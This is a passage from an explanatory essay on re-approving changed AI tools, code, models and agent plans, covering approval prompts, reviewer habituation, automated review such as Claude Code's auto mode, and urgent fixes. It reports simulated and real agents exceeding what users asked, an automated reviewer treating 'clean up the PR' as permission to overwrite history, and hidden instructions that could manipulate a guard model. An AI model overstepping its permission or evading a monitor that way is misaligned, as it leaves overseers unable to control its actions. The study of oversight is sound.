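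A fixed minimum of 92% limits the total decline over any number of updates. If the criterion instead allowed each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the previous one, the result could fall from 94% to 84% in ten updates.

### What approval in advance gains and gives up

In the notation introduced at the start, an advance approval covers a set S of future versions, defined by the plan's limits and tests. Improvements and repairs in S can then reach users without waiting for a reviewer, and the reviewer can carefully consider a whole class of changes at once. The maker also commits to the tests before knowing how a particular update will perform.

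In exchange, the reviewer gives up reviewing each actual change before people use it. If the tests omit something important, every later update can have the same fault. A maker can also write a plan so broad that almost nothing needs a new review. Schnurr notes that providers under the AI Act face a similar strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment.

A change can also stay within its plan and still cause problems in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery. Other systems use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the makers of the other systems validated them with the old scores, so the ward alarms may now work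 less well even though nobody has changed them. The hospital should record which systems depend on the score and test them together after an update, even when the update needs no new approval.

A customer of a hosted model can write a small plan of this kind. The invoice company could approve repairs to the same model in advance, provided the new version still reads at least 93% of a saved set of invoices correctly and never pays the wrong account. The manager's 200 invoices would be too few for this test. The plan should have an end date, and any change to its tests should need a new approval, because anyone who can edit the tests can decide which versions pass.

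### One test for four kinds of artifact

A changed tool, code, model or plan needs a new approval if it differs from the last version a person reviewed in a way that affects anything the approval relied on. The exception is a kind of change that the approver accepted in advance and that has passed the agreed tests. Otherwise, the existing approval stands. If nobody can tell whether a change affects something the approval relied on, the software should ask the approver. Gerrit applies part of this test when it keeps votes after a rebase that leaves the diff unchanged, but it doesn't check the surrounding code.

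Someone other than the maker of the change should apply the test where possible. The table uses the examples from earlier sections.

| Artifact | What the approval relied on | The approval stands | A new approval is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice tool | It reads invoices from one folder and does nothing else | The server sends the same fields in another order | The tool can also send email, or its description tells the model to fetch five years of invoices |
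| Code change | The limit is 500, and `pay` waits for the bookkeeper to confirm | A rebase leaves the three lines and `pay` as they were | The limit becomes 5000, or `pay` sends the money at once |
| Hosted model | It read the saved invoices accurately under the recorded settings | The provider repairs a fault, and the result stays within limits the manager accepted in advance | The result falls below those limits, or a different model answers under the same name |
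| Agent's plan | The assistant checks the total, then emails only the bookkeeper | The assistant checks the total before marking duplicates, and does both before the email | The assistant checks against purchase orders instead of statements, or emails a supplier |

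## Asking people to approve again

Once a change counts as material, someone has to decide whether to approve it. Suppose the invoice tool gains the ability to send email, and the bookkeeper sees a box that reads "invoices has been updated. Allow?" They will probably click "allow", because the box doesn't show what changed.

### What the request should contain

A better request might look like this:

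```
Tool:         invoices, version 1.5.0
You approved: version 1.4.0, on 3 March
Changed by:   the tool's maker, using its usual key
Text:         - Reads invoices from the shared folder.
              + Reads and emails invoices from the shared folder.
New ability:  Can send invoices to any email address
Reversible:   No. Nobody can recall a sent email
For now:      Version 1.4.0 keeps running
```

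The comparison starts from the last version the bookkeeper reviewed. Similarly, when a company administrator refreshes an approved app, ChatGPT shows changes to existing tools as a diff and leaves new tools switched off, according to OpenAI.

A diff often doesn't show what a change makes possible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about AI agents and files, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. An approval request therefore needs a separate line stating what the change newly allows. Software should derive that line from the tool's inputs and permissions where it can.

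The maker's explanation is useful too, if the request labels it as the maker's claim. When the hosting company Fly.io wanted more permissions for its GitHub app, users got a standard email saying the app was "requesting additional access". The company explained in *Updated permissions for our GitHub app for our PaaS* which new features needed the permissions, and told users they could ignore the request forever.

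For code, the request should name a person who can answer questions about the change. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company. Of those asked how reviewing had changed since AI began writing code, 49% said code authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often.

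The request also has to reach someone able to judge it. The bookkeeper can decide whether invoices may be emailed outside the company, but probably not whether a new software library is safe. If an update includes both changes, the software should send the question about the library to an administrator.

Finally, the approver needs to be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend this distinction in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. With that choice, the bookkeeper could refuse email in every future version instead of being asked again after each release.

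### How people respond to repeated prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in an earlier report. The company infers that many of them approve by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but that rate is a poor comparison for single commands because people may reject a plan as a matter of taste.

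For an experiment, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, which they should have refused. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own files.

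A field experiment on Android phones, published in 2018, gives clearer evidence of habituation, the weakening of a response as the same stimulus repeats. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps every weekday. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had used a quiz to check that they knew which ones. When the warning always looked the same, the share of dangerous apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. When its appearance kept changing, it fell only to 76%. Varying a warning's appearance can therefore slow habituation but not stop it.

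Code reviewers show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less certain. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Inline comments fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, but they didn't measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments.

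Asking less often doesn't guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

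The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the group with fewer prompts did worse.

Wang, Li and Tian (May 2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the products ask people to approve actions as they arise. They argue that this gives strong protection but demands the most effort, and that users turn into "OK-button machines". The review includes no user study. They claim that people click through more than 90% of browser security warnings, but the paper they cite for this is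 about the alarms that professional security analysts handle.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Software that learns from past answers could mistake these choices for a preference, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may only mean the user is tired of being asked.

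### Why most rejections are wrong

Even attentive reviewers face a problem of numbers. Suppose that one change in 1,000 is harmful, and that reviewers reject 60% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. These rates are assumptions, chosen to be generous to the reviewers. For every 1,000 changes, they make on average

- 1 × 0.60 = 0.6 correct rejections, and
- 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 wrong ones.

The share of rejections that are correct is 0.6 / 50.6, or about 1%. Meanwhile, 40% of harmful changes still pass.

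A reviewer who handles 20 changes a week would see a harmful one about once a year. For each harmful change they stop, they hold up 83 harmless ones and hear complaints about them. It would be natural for them to become more lenient, and this would look like an improvement in the records, because a reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reviewers in the example.

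These reviewers are assumed to read the changes, yet they also approve about 95% of them, close to the rate in Claude Code. To learn whether its reviewers are paying attention, an organisation has to plant harmful changes and count how many they catch, as Anthropic did with its testers.

Reducing wrong rejections from 5% to 1% would raise the share of rejections that are correct to about 6%. Clearer requests may help people make fewer wrong rejections. The other way to raise the share is to show people fewer harmless changes.

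### Whether review can keep pace

The number of changes is growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company had come close to that goal. Because it also had more developers, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

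| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Based on the shares and the growth in volume, the total number of pull requests with a commented human review rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as the number of reviewers did. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

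The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But reverts miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that has become harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which didn't limit spending on AI tools.

Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that adding AI reviewers doesn't by itself reduce the burden on human reviewers. Most respondents who used AI to review code said it had made their reviews better and faster, but they found it no easier to keep up with the volume than developers who didn't use it. This doesn't show that the tools fail to help, because overloaded developers may be more likely to turn to AI. Among all respondents, 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said it had become less common.

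A company that doubles its output must add reviewers, accept shallower reviews or choose which changes people will read. If it doesn't choose, the outcome will depend on how busy the reviewers are.

### Letting software review first

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model makes most of these choices. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first let through harmless actions such as reading files. The model then judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

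The argument for this design is that software doesn't get tired. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from Anthropic's experiment, compared with 13.6% for the testers. In an earlier test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. However, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

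In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In others, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. The reviewer extended old approvals to new actions, which is the mistake it should prevent.

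Wang and colleagues object that using one model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent with hidden instructions may be able to manipulate the model guarding it in the same way. A better model also can't supply facts that the user never stated, such as which files are confidential. They found in their review no product that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans.

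Automated review also creates another thing to approve, because someone has to decide that a particular model, with particular instructions, may approve changes on people's behalf. If the provider later updates the model, that decision goes out of date like any other approval. The organisation should record the reviewing model's version and test it again with planted changes after each update.

Automated review can instead sort the changes and leave the final decision to people. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and a filter sends people 9 of them along with a tenth of the harmless ones. People then receive about 1,000 requests instead of 10,000. If they still catch 60% of the harmful changes they see, they stop 5.4 on average, compared with 6 when they reviewed everything. The filter improves safety only if the lighter load raises their catch rate above two thirds. At 80%, they would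 stop 7.2.

### What runs while a decision is pending

Until someone answers, the software can keep the old version running, run the new one with restrictions, or run nothing.

| Option | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | A copy that still works | Its known flaws stay open |
| New version with the old permissions | A platform that enforces permissions | New code can still misuse the access it already had |
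| Nothing | A way to switch the artifact off | Work stops, and people may approve just to resume it |

GitHub uses the second option for apps that connect to its service. When an app's maker asks for more permissions, the app keeps its current ones until the account owner agrees. Some features may fail in the meantime. The maker may already have changed the app's code, but GitHub still controls what the app can access.

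Google's Chrome browser disables an extension when an update needs access that the user hasn't granted. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (Idrees, 2025), a developer complains that this happened after a small bug fix that requested no new access. A member of the Chromium team replied that the release had added a request for access to `http://localhost:3000`, an address that developers often use for testing on their own machines. Chrome applied the rule as intended, but users lost the extension until they approved access that the developer hadn't noticed requesting.

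Makers can also lose users when their software is disabled. In *losing 50000 chrome extension users*, Maddock describes adding a permission to an extension to get around the browser's pop-up blocker. Many users didn't accept it. Maddock then made the permission optional, so that the extension asked for it only when needed, but Google took 12 hours to approve the fix, and the extension lost more users in that time. Asking at the moment of use also gives people a concrete reason to judge, and people who don't need the feature never see the request.

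Customers often can't keep the old version of a remote service, because the maker runs the code and usually replaces it for everyone at once. Even ChatGPT's snapshot of an approved tool doesn't preserve the server's code. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, says that teams usually leave old tools in place for two or three further submissions. This keeps the approved tools working during a review, but if the maker removes them, the customer can only restrict the new version or stop using it.

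### Urgent fixes

Holding updates back is riskiest when they fix a security flaw. Once a maker publishes the update, attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. A developer in the same OpenAI thread reported that review of an app update took about two weeks.

A review may justify only a short delay in fixing a known flaw. In the earlier example, one change in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 60% of harmful changes, so reviewing an update has a 0.06% chance of stopping a harmful one. If the wait gives attackers more than a 0.06% chance of exploiting the flaw, and the damage would be similar, holding back the fix does more harm than good. A longer wait may be justified if the update is more suspicious than average, for instance because it comes from an unfamiliar publisher or adds an ability unrelated to the flaw.

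Staying on an old version also has a time limit. GitHub warned customers who run one version of its Enterprise Server on their own machines that support would end on 25 August 2026. After that date it would release no patches for that version, "even for critical security issues".

An organisation therefore needs a faster way to approve urgent fixes, but an attacker who has taken over a maker's account can label any release urgent. Teams also weaken other safeguards in emergencies, as Manji's did when it suspended its merge rules.

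The fast route should accept only a fix that adds no new abilities, and someone should confirm through a separate channel that the flaw is real. The approval can expire after a few days, which forces a full review while the fix protects users. If nobody can confirm the flaw in time, the organisation can switch the tool off, which protects it from both the flaw and a false fix. With the invoice tool off, the bookkeeper would open invoices by hand for a few days.
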